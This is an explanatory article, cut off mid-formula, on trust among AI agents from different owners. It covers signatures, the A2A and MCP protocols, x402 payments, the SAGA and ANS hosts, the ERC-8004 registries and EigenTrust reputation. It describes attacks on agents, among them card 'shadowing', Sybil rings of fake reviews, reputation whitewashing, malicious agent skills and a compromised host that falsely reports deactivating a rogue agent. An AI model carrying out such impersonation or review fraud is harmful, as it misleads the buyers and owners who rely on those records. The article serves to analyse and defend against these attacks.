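# Decentralised trust networks for swarms of AI agents: single points of failure and the problem of bootstrapping trust

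## What it means for one agent to trust another

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as running other software, sending messages or making payments. A swarm is a group of agents that work together or trade with one another, with or without anyone in charge. Many swarms depend on a host, which is a machine, service or lead agent that the others rely on for identity, permission or instructions. A host keeps things simple, but it is a single point of failure. If it breaks down or an attacker takes it over, every agent that relies on it is affected. Decentralised trust networks are attempts to do without a host. Each agent decides for itself which others to rely on, using signed identities, shared records, its own past dealings or tests of the work. The hard part is establishing trust in the first place without a central authority, and maintaining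 it when anyone can create any number of agents.

Agent A trusts agent B to the extent that A acts on B's output, or gives B data, money or access, without first checking that doing so is safe.

Agents with different owners still deal with each other fairly rarely. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They found that companies seldom connect agents on purpose, except in coding tools where a lead agent assigns sub-tasks to workers. But agents have begun to trade across company lines. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete a purchase. Personal agents such as the open-source OpenClaw already check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems on the open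 web, with no list of approved counterparties to consult.

### Twenty strangers and four questions

Suppose a furniture retailer's purchasing agent needs a forecast of next season's demand. It has two years of sales records and a small budget. It searches a public directory and finds 20 agents that offer data analysis, each listed with a name, a description of its skills and a price. The retailer has never dealt with any of them.

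*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar request (analyse a dataset, write a report, draw the figures) to show how agent networks differ from file-sharing networks. Someone who requests a file can compare what arrives with the file's known digital fingerprint. A good forecast has no fingerprint to compare against, so the retailer may find out only next season whether it bought one, or may never find out.

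The purchasing agent has four things to settle about each of the 20:

1. Is this the same party as before?
2. Who answers for it?
3. Will it do the work well?
4. What may it be allowed to do?

These questions are easy to confuse because, among people, the answer to one often comes with answers to the others. A shopkeeper who recognises the accountant also knows where the accountant's office is and roughly how good last year's books were. Among agents, one answer may not reveal the others. Agent 7 may have used the same identity for a year without anyone knowing who owns it. Agent 8 may belong to a registered company with a street address and still produce poor forecasts. Agent 9 may produce excellent forecasts and sell a copy of the sales records to a competitor. If the purchasing agent removes customers' names from the data before sending it, it limits the harm any of the 20 agents can do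 but learns nothing about which of them can forecast.

The only real dependence among these questions is that the third relies on the first. Evidence about quality usually comes from past work, which is evidence about Agent 7 only if the party now using that name did that work. Even then, the inference is weaker than it would be for a person, because the owner of Agent 7 can replace the model behind it overnight and keep the name.

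Reid and colleagues call two of the questions attribution and authorisation. Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents whose actions produced it, and to the people or firms behind those agents. Authorisation means making sure that an agent acts with a mandate from the person or firm it serves. This gets harder when agents delegate. If Agent 7 passes the data-cleaning to a helper that the retailer has never heard of, the helper should get no more access than Agent 7 had, and preferably less.

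Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, list the origin of information and a group's capacity to withstand bad members alongside identity, ability, permission and accountability. Both matter because trusting each agent is not enough to trust the whole group. The central point of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) is that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, for instance through collusion or through errors that spread from one agent to the next. Even if the retailer answered all four questions about Agent 7 carefully, it would still be exposed to whatever Agent 7 relies on.

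### Keys, certificates and credentials

Most of the technical tools for identity use a pair of very large numbers, a private key and a public key. An agent's owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Software computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. So if a forecast in March and an offer in June both carry valid signatures from the same key, the purchasing agent can conclude that the same key holder sent both. Unless someone has stolen the key, this answers the first question, but not the other three.

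In a certificate, an authority states that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a web domain, and signs the statement with its own key. To check that signature, the reader needs the authority's public key, which may itself come with a certificate from a higher authority. The chain must end at a trust anchor, which the reader trusts without further proof and derives other trust from. Web browsers come with a list of trust anchors, the root certificates that the browser's maker has approved. A certificate can help with the second question, though many website certificates prove only that someone controls the domain.

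A decentralised identifier is a string of text that its holder can create without an authority having to issue it. It leads to a small document containing the holder's public keys, in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Depending on the variety, the document is stored on a blockchain or an ordinary web server, or software derives it from the identifier itself. In many varieties the holder can replace an old key and keep the identifier, which is impossible when the key itself serves as the identifier. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes one scheme for communication between agents, the Agent Network Protocol, that uses these identifiers so that agents can find one another openly. The drawback of needing no issuer is that the owner of Agent 7 can quickly create a thousand more identifiers.

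Verifiable credentials restore some outside evidence. An issuer signs a statement about a holder, who presents it on request, and the recipient checks the issuer's signature. Agent 7 might hold one from a business register stating which firm operates it, and another from a testing laboratory giving its score on a forecasting test. The general word for a signed statement about another party or a piece of work is an attestation. Good credentials can help the purchasing agent with the second question and even the third. But it needs a reason to believe the laboratory, which Agent 7's owner could have founded last week. The purchasing agent therefore still needs a trust anchor, whatever format the credential uses. Storing the credential on a blockchain makes it hard to alter later, but as Zhu and colleagues concede, a blockchain cannot determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct.

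### What the common protocols leave open

Today's agent protocols mostly deal with connection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, links an agent to tools such as databases, calendars and search engines, each behind a program called a server. The release post for the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. According to the specification's *Overview* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients and servers normally attach their names to their messages, but those names are self-reported, the protocol does not verify them, and developers should not rely on them for security.

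The same holds for what a tool does. The writer of a server can label a tool "read-only", and an agent might then use it without asking the agent's owner. A March post on these labels, also from Model Context Protocol (2026), acknowledges that a server with such a label can still delete the user's files. The protocol's designers therefore treat every label as a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it based on what it knows about the server. This is sensible, but it assumes that the client already has a way to judge whether to trust an unfamiliar server.

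The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol carries messages between agents with different owners. Google released it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). An agent's owner publishes a card at a fixed web address. The card describes who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent, the client, reads the card and sends a message, which can open a task. The result comes back as an "artifact", such as a finished report. The client sees the card and the task's progress, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. *A2ABreak*, a 2026 security analysis of the protocol, concludes that the client therefore cannot verify what the remote agent does with the data it receives. This leaves most of the fourth question unanswered for a retailer about to send off two years of sales records.

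A signature on an A2A card can help a client detect changes to the card, but it doesn't establish whether the signer should be trusted. Ghumare explains the signing procedure in the second part of *A2A v1.0* (2026). The owner's software puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and then signs it. The client fetches the public key and checks the signature. In an attack called "shadowing", an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, to divert work to itself. The check fails if the attacker leaves the old signature on the altered card, but passes if the attacker signs the copy with a new key. Ghumare advises clients to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. A2A offers no help with that decision. It does not even define a standard registry (a directory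 of agents and their services), so each client has to choose which catalogue to search.

Payment has its own protocols, the best known of which is x402. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed it, and a foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google, has run it since July 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how it works. An agent requests something from a server, which replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and the payment terms. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and a third party, called the facilitator, verifies the payment and settles it on a blockchain. Because the buyer pays before receiving the result, a dishonest seller can keep the money and send nothing, as *A402* (2026) points out. If a forecast does arrive, the receipt proves that the retailer paid for it, but not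 that the forecast is any good.

These defects are not limited to one protocol. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) modelled x402 and three rivals, and traced security violations to missing links between the stages of a purchase, which meant that a payment's effect could differ from what the user had authorised. Yao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agent Network*, describe the general problem as a difference between syntax and meaning. A message can be well formed and come from a verified sender but still be dangerous to act on. Their example is an urgent request to wire $480,000 to a supplier's "updated" account. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) gives a case closer to the retailer's. An orchestrator (a lead agent that hands out tasks) receives a summary marked "Low Risk", but the protocols give it no way to demand proof of which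 data the other agent analysed.

### Free identities and missing records

Now suppose one person runs 12 of the 20 agents. Each has its own name and key, and 11 positive reviews from the others. A purchasing agent that picked at random would choose one of this person's agents 60 per cent of the time, and one that asked all 20 for a recommendation and followed the majority would do so every time. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain influence or fake a record.

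An agent can whitewash its reputation using only one identity at a time. For example, Agent 9 sells a worthless forecast, gets bad reviews, disappears, and returns the next morning as Agent 21 with no reviews.

Agent 14 has no reviews either. It is honest and very good, but its owner only switched it on yesterday, so its record looks the same as Agent 21's. Getting its first customer is an example of the bootstrapping problem, which is how to establish the first trust, either for a newcomer without a record or for a new network where nobody has one. Buyers who welcome newcomers make it easier to be Agent 9, but refusing them would shut out Agent 14. Reputation is an estimate of how an agent will behave, computed from records of its past behaviour. It has to deal with both problems, and theorists have proved limits on how well any formula can do this.

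Language models have probably made it easier to disguise untrustworthy software. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. Most of those servers may be legitimate, but a tidy description and working code are now even weaker evidence than before that somebody made an effort.

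Computer scientists met these problems long before language models. Zhu and colleagues trace cooperation among software agents back to the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, in which one agent announces a task, others bid and the first awards the work. They note that forged announcements or bids could already misdirect the protocol. From about 2000, file-sharing networks connected huge numbers of strangers' computers, and researchers on those networks and on open multi-agent systems, which anyone's agent may join, began serious work on reputation systems. Zhang and colleagues describe two from file-sharing research, EigenTrust and PowerTrust, which combine the scores that participants give one another into a score for the whole network. They caution that these methods assume fairly stable identities and do not deal with a participant whose code changes. The old results still apply to AI agents,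 but an agent's owner can break the assumption of stable identity at will.

### Four answers

The setting determines how much of this the purchasing agent must settle alone, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three. Inside one organisation, trust rests on provenance, because the firm knows where its agents came from. Under a shared framework, such as a marketplace with rules of entry, a mediator supplies trust. In an open setting, trust is "verified or absent". The retailer and its 20 strangers are in this third setting.

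One proposal is to bring the agents back under a trusted host that identifies, admits and polices them, so the buyer has to judge only the host. Another is to put identities and reviews into open registries that no single party controls and every buyer can read, such as those of ERC-8004, a standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. A third is for the buyer to build trust from its own dealings and those of agents it already relies on, so that it ignores praise that strangers give one another. The fourth is to spend less effort on rating agents and more on checking their work, through tests, proofs or a deposit that the seller loses if someone shows that it cheated.

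## The case for a single trusted host

With a trusted host, the retailer's purchasing agent would have one stranger to judge instead of 20. Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, argues for this on behalf of ordinary users. People already give agents access to their email and finances, yet researchers who examined collections of add-on skills for OpenClaw and similar agents found that 12 to 20 per cent of the skills were malicious. Riley doubts that filters will catch them all, and would rather have "boring" institutions test software for everyone, so that people can use an agent without becoming security experts.

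A host can do three different jobs. As an orchestrator, it directs the other agents in its swarm. As a platform, it issues identities and permissions to agents that otherwise run on their own. As a curated directory, it lists agents that its editors have examined and approved.

Orchestrators work best when one organisation owns every agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of setting up a new employee, which requires a personnel agent to coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up pay. The firm configured all three and can switch them off, so it needs little outside proof of who they are. The agents can still fail together, for instance when they are built on similar models and all mishandle the same input. But the firm controls only its own agents, so its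 orchestrator cannot vouch for the 20 strangers, and the retailer needs a platform or a directory to do that.

### SAGA, from registration to revocation

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform in enough detail to build and reports a working implementation. The platform's host, called the Provider, keeps separate registries of users and agents, and hands out the keys that agents need to contact each other.

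A person has to register before any agent can. The person chooses an email address as an identifier, creates a key pair and gets a certificate for the public key. An outside identity service then confirms to the Provider that the person is human, which is meant to stop agents from registering themselves or their copies.

The owner can now register an agent, whose identifier is the owner's identifier followed by a name, as in ana@example.com:forecaster. The owner signs and submits the agent's network address, a long-term public key and a batch of one-time keys. The Provider checks the signatures, confirms that nobody else has registered the same identifier or address, and then signs the record.

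The owner also writes a contact policy, which sets out who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each may use. One rule might allow 10 keys to any calendar agent at company.com, and another 15 to Alice's calendar agent there. The most specific rule applies, so Alice's agent gets 15. An agent that matches no rule gets no keys.

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to reach Agent 7. It asks the Provider, which checks Agent 7's policy and the number of keys left. If both allow contact, the Provider sends Agent 7's address, its public keys and a one-time key. The purchasing agent verifies the owner's signatures on these, connects directly to Agent 7 and presents the one-time key with its own proof of registration.

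The two agents then work out a shared secret using Diffie-Hellman key exchange. It starts from a large prime number p and another number g, both public. Agent 7 keeps a number x secret, and its one-time public key is gˣ mod p (the remainder when gˣ is divided by p). The purchasing agent keeps y secret, and its long-term public key is gʸ mod p. Each raises the other's public key to the power of its own secret number, and both get the shared secret, gˣʸ mod p. This is secure on the assumption that someone who sees only the two public keys, as the Provider does, cannot feasibly compute the shared secret.

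Agent 7 uses the shared secret to encrypt a token that records who may use it, when it expires and how many requests it covers. The purchasing agent attaches the token to every request, and Agent 7 checks all three each time. The Provider is not involved again until the token runs out.

If the purchasing agent turns out to be abusive, Agent 7's owner can block it by changing the contact policy. An owner can also deactivate their own agent altogether, but not anyone else's. Blocking an agent stops it from getting new keys, though a token that it already holds may work until it expires or reaches its limit. The size of the token therefore determines how much harm a hijacked agent can do. Small tokens are safer but slower, because the delay for m requests is

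(round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × m/Q, rounding m/Q up to a whole number,

where Q is the number of requests per token. Syros and colleagues measured the cryptography at 7 milliseconds. If the round trip takes 100, a token for one request adds 107 milliseconds to every request, while a token for ten adds about 11 but lets a hijacker make up to ten requests before it has to go back to the Provider.

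Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight attacks by a hostile agent. Seven failed, including attempts to use an expired token, to use a token stolen from another agent and to impersonate a registered agent. In the eighth, the attacker held a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long the token stayed useful. They also had pairs of agents schedule a meeting, file an expense report and write a blog post. SAGA added about a sixth of a second to these tasks, which took between 27 seconds and six minutes.

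Before presenting *SAGA* at a security conference, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) also modelled the protocol in two programs that search for flaws or prove their absence. They proved that an attacker who can intercept and forge any message on the network, but cannot break the cryptography, cannot read the agents' messages or impersonate a registered agent. They estimated that the system could support about 270 million agents. That figure depends on long-lived tokens, because at the 100,000 to 200,000 requests a minute they measured, each of those agents could return to the Provider at most about once a day.

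For the retailer, SAGA mainly identifies who is responsible for an agent. The contact policy protects the agent that receives a request, so in this sale it protects Agent 7 from its customers. The purchasing agent learns which registered person owns Agent 7, but not whether the forecasts are good or what will happen to the sales records. SAGA also does not try to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads.

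### Names built on web domains

The Agent Name Service (ANS) has more industry support. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, modelled it on the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as example.com into a server's address. In their design, a registration authority checks each applicant, a certificate authority issues its certificate, and clients can search for agents by ability as well as by name. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, simplified the names and tied each one to a web domain. An agent's name might now be ans://v1.0.0.forecaster.example.com, where v1.0.0 is the software version.

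To register, the owner has to place a value chosen by the registration authority in the domain's records or on its website, which normally requires control of the domain. The authority then arranges two certificates, one that secures the domain, as for any website, and one that ties the agent's key to that version of the software. It also enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record designed so that anyone can detect changes to old entries. The owner is supposed to register a new version whenever the software changes.

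Software computes a digital fingerprint of each log entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, which the operator signs. A change to any entry would change that last fingerprint. To prove that a particular entry is in a log of a billion entries, the operator has to supply only about 30 fingerprints, which take up less than a kilobyte.

Courtney and colleagues limit the registration authority to establishing who an agent is, and leave audits and behaviour to other services. Even for identity, the minimum check is weak, because it proves only control of a domain. In the example they use to introduce ANS, a payment agent is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, which may be a fake on a look-alike domain. The owner of the fake could register it too. Proof of the company's legal identity would help to expose the fraud, but it is optional.

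*AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) makes the public case for ANS. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, a domain name seller that helped develop the standard and runs its own ANS registry. Sine argues that DNS gave businesses names that customers could recognise anywhere on the web, and that without an equivalent for agents, each large company will build a closed system that favours its preferred merchants. Despite GoDaddy's commercial interest, this is a good argument for common names, because a buyer could leave one marketplace and still recognise the same seller in another.

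Sine also writes that ANS lets a business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Under the April specification, ANS can prove only which version the owner declared and when. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what is actually running to future work. Sine gives the example of a supplier that buys a procurement agent and nudges it towards the supplier's products. ANS monitors might notice the sale if the domain changed hands, but they would probably miss it if the supplier bought the whole company and left the domain in that company's name.

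Until ANS has a market of interoperable registration authorities, an agent depends on its registration authority much as a SAGA agent depends on the Provider. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* calls the registration authority "the central orchestrator". When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch the project, one supporter promised "no gatekeeper". The April specification does allow any organisation to run a registration authority, but it leaves the market of interoperable authorities for later.

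### Lists of approved software

A curated directory can check how an agent's owner will treat a customer's data, which neither SAGA nor ANS does. The Data Transfer Initiative, which Riley heads, runs such a directory, the Data Trust Registry, for services that receive personal data at a user's request. The registry's core questions are who is behind the software, what their privacy policy and security methods are, and what they tell users about the data. Riley thinks agents need the same scrutiny.

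This is the most useful of the three kinds of host for the retailer, but probably the slowest, because somebody has to read the policies and judge the answers. Agent 14, the excellent newcomer, would have to wait for approval, though an approved list can help a new network get started.

### What one accountable party can do

A host can make false identities much harder to get. If the person who runs 12 of the 20 agents has only one SAGA account, all 12 identifiers begin with the same email address, so the purchasing agent can ignore the 132 reviews those agents gave one another. Agent 9 also cannot come back as Agent 21 under a new owner's name.

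All this depends on how good the identity check is. Syros and colleagues treat Sybil attacks as solved because every agent has a unique identifier and a registered owner. But the identity service they describe certifies only that a user is human, not that the user has no other account. A person with 12 email addresses, or with 11 friends willing to help, might still get all 12 agents admitted under different names. Under ANS, the owner of one domain can create any number of names beneath it, though they all visibly share that domain.

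A host can also cut off a bad agent for everyone at once. Without a host, if one buyer catches Agent 9 selling customers' data, the other buyers have no automatic way to find out. An ANS registration authority can revoke the agent's certificates, and Courtney and colleagues want the revocation to appear in public status records within five minutes. The authority can also reversibly "suppress" an agent, which removes it from the directories that follow the log. It must check the evidence itself before doing this and not rely on a single monitor's word, because otherwise a competitor could get Agent 7 removed with one false report.

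SAGA is more restrictive, since only an agent's owner may deactivate it. But a Provider could still isolate an agent by refusing it any new keys and letting its tokens run out. No host can protect a buyer whose software ignores revocations or who deals with Agent 9 outside the system.

A host's records could also help if the retailer and Agent 7's owner have a dispute. The ANS log can show which version was registered, on which domain and when, and a SAGA Provider could keep a list of contact requests. Neither would contain the forecast or the conversation about it, so a dispute over the forecast's quality would need other evidence.

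The retailer can sue a named owner, but not a cryptographic key. It can perhaps also sue a host that admitted the owner carelessly, if a contract or the law makes the host responsible. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) adds that people are less likely to do harm when others can trace an agent's actions back to them. ("Byzantine" describes participants that may do anything, including lie.) Riley thinks the law is far from ready, and points out that the European Union's rules on reporting serious AI incidents have a large gap where agents are concerned. For now, a host mainly makes it possible to find someone to hold liable, though that person may not have to pay.

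### What every agent takes on faith

Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the protocol, although it may try to learn who talks to whom. Every agent on the platform has to rely on the same assumption.

Relying on a single host means trusting its keys. Anyone who steals a signing key can vouch for false records in the host's name. In the version of SAGA that Syros and colleagues tested, the certificate authority was part of the Provider, so an intruder who took over both could have certified a false owner and then registered agents under that name. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if someone stole the key that signs the ANS log, every record in it would become untrustworthy. Their main safeguard is to post the log's top fingerprint on an independent public ledger, so that a thief cannot alter past records unnoticed.

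The host must also be available. If the SAGA Provider goes offline, agents that hold tokens can continue until the tokens run out, but agents without them cannot start a conversation. With 2f + 1 copies of the Provider, the service survives the failure of any f of them, so a service with five copies survives the failure of two. The ANS specification sets a target of 99.9 per cent uptime for the registration authority, which still allows almost nine hours of outage a year. Agents that have already registered can keep talking during an outage.

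The host's judgement matters because everyone inherits its mistakes. If an identity service accepts a forged passport, every agent on the platform sees a verified owner. If a directory's reviewers misread a privacy policy, every buyer who relies on the list gets the same wrong answer. The purchasing agent could ask for a second opinion, but it would then have to judge strangers for itself again.

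Impartiality is harder to check from outside. A host that sells forecasts itself could keep finding small faults in its rivals' applications. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) argues that whoever runs a closed space can apply its published rules as they please, out of sight. Kroehl's company offers a competing system, in which anyone can check whether the host has followed its own admission rules by recomputing the results from public data. Even so, Kroehl calls SAGA strong within a single administrative domain, where everyone already accepts the same authority.

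A dishonest host can also go beyond favouritism. Laws and colleagues, two of whom helped to design SAGA, show that a compromised Provider could claim to have deactivated a rogue agent but leave it running, or refuse contacts that the owner had allowed. Users can catch some of this by sending test requests whose right answers they already know, provided the Provider cannot tell the tests from ordinary traffic. A stronger defence is to spread the Provider over several machines and require most of them to agree on every operation, but this makes the service far slower and would not stop any of those machines from leaking the personal data owners gave when they registered.

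## The case for open registries and public reputation

A registry's host can favour agents it has ties to because it decides who gets in and what each entry says. Supporters of open registries want to take away both powers. Anyone could register an agent, read any agent's record or add a review, and no operator could alter or refuse an entry.

The usual tool for this is a blockchain, a record that many computers keep in identical copies and add to under shared rules, without deleting earlier entries. A blockchain such as Ethereum also supports smart contracts, small programs that each of these computers runs in the same way. If the registry is a smart contract, reading it is free, and its rules apply equally to everyone who pays the small fee to add an entry.

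In *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, Singh (2026) argues that familiar systems of trust all depend on a company in the middle, such as a marketplace that keeps reviews or a card network that reverses disputed payments. Agents that work across companies and countries have no such company in common. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) add that digital signatures don't solve the problem, because whoever keeps the records can still omit records they dislike. The public log of the Agent Name Service would expose the removal of an old entry, but cannot help an agent whose entry the registration authority never accepted.

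### The three registries of ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) began as an extension of A2A, which assumes that agents already trust each other. Its registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and, according to Singh, now run on more than 20 compatible networks. The standard is still a draft and has already been redesigned once.

An agent's owner adds it to the Identity Registry by calling the contract's "register" function, which creates a token with the next free number. The token is the same type used for digital collectibles, so the owner can give it away or sell it. The number, the network and the contract's address together identify the agent uniquely worldwide, for example as "agent 4,205 on Base" (Base is one of the compatible networks). The token also links to a registration file, which gives the agent's name, a description and the addresses where others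 can reach it through A2A or MCP.

Nobody vets an application to register an agent. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, concedes that it can tie the registration file to the agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says a useful identity should link the operator, the software version, the wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. ERC-8004 has room for most of this but requires little of it, so an owner can register an agent without giving a legal name or saying which model it runs on.

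The Reputation Registry accepts reviews of an agent from any blockchain address except those of the agent's owner and anyone the owner has authorised to operate it. A review consists of a number, a count of its decimal places and up to two tags that name what the number measures. The number 9977 with two decimal places means 99.77, which might be the percentage of time the agent was online. Other reviews might record seconds or dollars, and the number can be negative to show a loss. The reviewer can also link to a longer file that describes the task and includes a receipt for an x402 payment.

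Reviewers can revoke their own reviews. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that the contract then marks the review as revoked and leaves it out of averages, but never deletes it. Anyone can attach a response to a review, so a seller can show that it gave a refund, and an outside analyst can warn that the review looks like spam.

An earlier version of the registry required the seller to authorise each customer's review in advance. In *ERC-8004*, the forum thread where developers discussed the drafts, one group asked the designers to drop this rule because it discouraged reviews without stopping false identities. They were right, because a seller can authorise fake customers as easily as real ones and has good reason to refuse unhappy ones. The current registry doesn't have this rule.

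The Validation Registry records checks on particular pieces of work. The agent's owner names a validator and publishes a link to the work and the work's digital fingerprint, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the task or verify a cryptographic proof. The standard doesn't specify the method or any penalty for dishonest validators. Singh reports that the developers have withdrawn this registry for rework, and Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* page lists only the other two contracts, which handle identities and reviews.

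To keep fees low, all three registries put only short entries on the blockchain:

| Registry | On the blockchain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent's number, owner's address, payment address, link to the registration file | Name, description, services and how to reach them |
| Reputation | Score, tags, whether the reviewer has revoked it, link to the review file and its fingerprint | Details of the task, proof of payment |
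| Validation | Validator's address, fingerprint of the work, result | The work itself and the evidence for the result |

A fingerprint lets a reader detect a change to a review file, but it can't recover the file if the server goes offline. A registration file on an ordinary web server has less protection, because the owner can rewrite it without leaving a trace on the blockchain.

### The purchasing agent reads the record

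Suppose all 20 data-analysis agents are registered under ERC-8004. The purchasing agent searches an index of the Identity Registry, reads the registration files and checks the reviews, but finds no overall score. The contract has a function that summarises an agent's reviews, but the caller must supply a list of the reviewers to count. The function then returns the plain average of those reviewers' unrevoked reviews, which the caller can limit to a single tag.

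Agent 12 is one of the 12 agents that belong to the same person. The other 11 have each given it 100. Three real customers have given it 70, 55 and 40. If the purchasing agent counts everyone, the average is

(11 × 100 + 70 + 55 + 40) / 14 ≈ 90.

If it counts only the real customers, the average is 55. The ban on self-rating makes no difference here because the owner registered each agent from a separate address.

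Singh advises buyers to count a review only if they know the reviewer or it comes with proof of payment. The retailer knows none of the reviewers. Proof of payment helps somewhat, but the owner of the 12 agents can have them pay one another, and loses only the transaction fees. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found signs of coordinated false identities behind most reviewers on each of the three networks it examined.

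Suppose the purchasing agent settles on Agent 7. It makes contact over A2A, pays through x402 and receives a plausible forecast, so it leaves a score of 80. Six months later the forecast turns out to be badly wrong. The purchasing agent revokes the 80 and posts a 30, and later buyers can see both. They still have to decide how much weight to give the 30. A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread argued that such scores predict very little, because the same agent can give a different result each time someone runs it. An average over many jobs can still show how often an unreliable agent does well. A bigger problem is that the owner may have replaced the model since most of the reviews came in.

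### Portability, censorship and public audit

Supporters of open registries stress portability most. CryptoSlate reported that Ethereum's official account promised "portable reputation" and AI services that work together without gatekeepers. A seller who leaves a closed marketplace usually leaves its reviews behind, which makes it hard to leave a marketplace that raises its fees. Any marketplace can read an ERC-8004 record, and *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) points out that any smart contract can too. A contract that holds a buyer's money until delivery could therefore demand a larger deposit from sellers with poor reviews.

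The record is less portable between blockchains. Singh notes that an agent with a good reputation on Base starts from zero on Arbitrum, another network. Its registration file can list its identities on other networks, but the registry does not verify the list. An identity is also a token, so its owner can sell it along with its reviews. The contract clears the payment address when the token is transferred, but a dishonest buyer still gets a reputation that someone else earned. Singh therefore tells customers to check when an identity last changed owner.

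De Rossi and colleagues also describe the identifier as "censorship-resistant". A competitor can't get Agent 7 removed with a false report, and a platform that sells its own forecasts can't remove rivals from the registry. This also means nobody can remove Agent 9 after it sells a customer's data. The protection covers only the registry, and most buyers will search through an index or a marketplace, whose operator can still hide an agent from them. It also depends on the contract's code, because some contracts let the holder of a special key replace that code, which gives the holder the same control over the registry as a host.

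The third claimed advantage is public audit. Outsiders have to trust that a closed platform calculated its star ratings honestly, but on an open registry they can recompute any score from the raw reviews, including the revoked ones, and compare different scoring methods on the same data. This access makes research such as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* possible.

Public audit reduces users' privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* objects that an open ledger exposes agents' workflows to anyone who wants to exploit them. A competitor could learn from the retailer's reviews which forecaster it uses and when it plans its orders. The paper proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An agent could prove that its score exceeds a threshold, and a customer could submit a review without revealing its address. But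 buyers who want to discount a ring of false reviewers need to know something about who wrote each review, so anonymous reviewers would have to prove some other fact that makes them credible.

### Separate scores for separate kinds of work

A plain average can mix different kinds of work, and it gives every reviewer the same weight. More openness would not correct either fault.

Chishti and colleagues designed AgentReputation mainly to correct the first. Each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Every finished task produces a record of the agent, the task, how it was checked, the outcome, the time, any later dispute or penalty, and the strength of the check. Checks are ranked in strength by how informative they are and how hard they are to fool. For software, a program that inspects the code without running it ranks lowest, automated tests rank higher, and a hostile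 review by experts ranks highest. A card's score counts only tasks of its kind, and gives more weight to recent tasks and stronger checks. A "policy engine" uses the card to decide which agent gets a job, what data it may see and how large a deposit it must put down.

In AgentReputation's example, someone needs a security audit of a financial smart contract that holds $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92 per cent success, as judged by automated tests. Agent β has completed 50 debugging tasks with 88 per cent success and 30 security audits with 85 per cent success, as judged by experts. A single score would favour α, which has the higher success rate and far more experience. AgentReputation ignores the debugging. Even if α had also completed ten security tasks, the system would still favour β if only automated scanners had checked α's work. It would reject α or ask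 it for a larger deposit.

Nobody has tested this. Chishti and colleagues present a conceptual framework, with no working system or experiments. They also leave open how to measure the strength of a check, so the published design is not enough to calculate a card's score.

Separate cards also hold less evidence each. If β succeeds in 85 per cent of 30 audits, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 94 per cent. The shortage would be worse for the retailer, because a card for seasonal forecasts gains only one meaningful result per customer per season. The cards are still a better basis for choosing an auditor than a pooled score, but buyers would often have to choose between a few relevant results and many irrelevant ones.

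### EigenTrust and the weight of each reviewer

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes the classic way to weight reviewers, developed for file-sharing networks. The method assumes that an agent that has served others well probably also rates them honestly. An agent's score therefore depends on the ratings it receives, each weighted by the rater's own score.

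The definition is circular, but it has a solution. First, every agent i rates every agent j that it has dealt with:

sᵢⱼ = number of good dealings − number of bad dealings.

Negative ratings then become zero, and each agent's remaining ratings are divided by their total, so that they add up to 1. The result, cᵢⱼ, is the share of i's trust that goes to j. Without this step, a dishonest agent could give its friends a rating of a million. The scores are the solution of

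t = (1 − a)C′t + ap.

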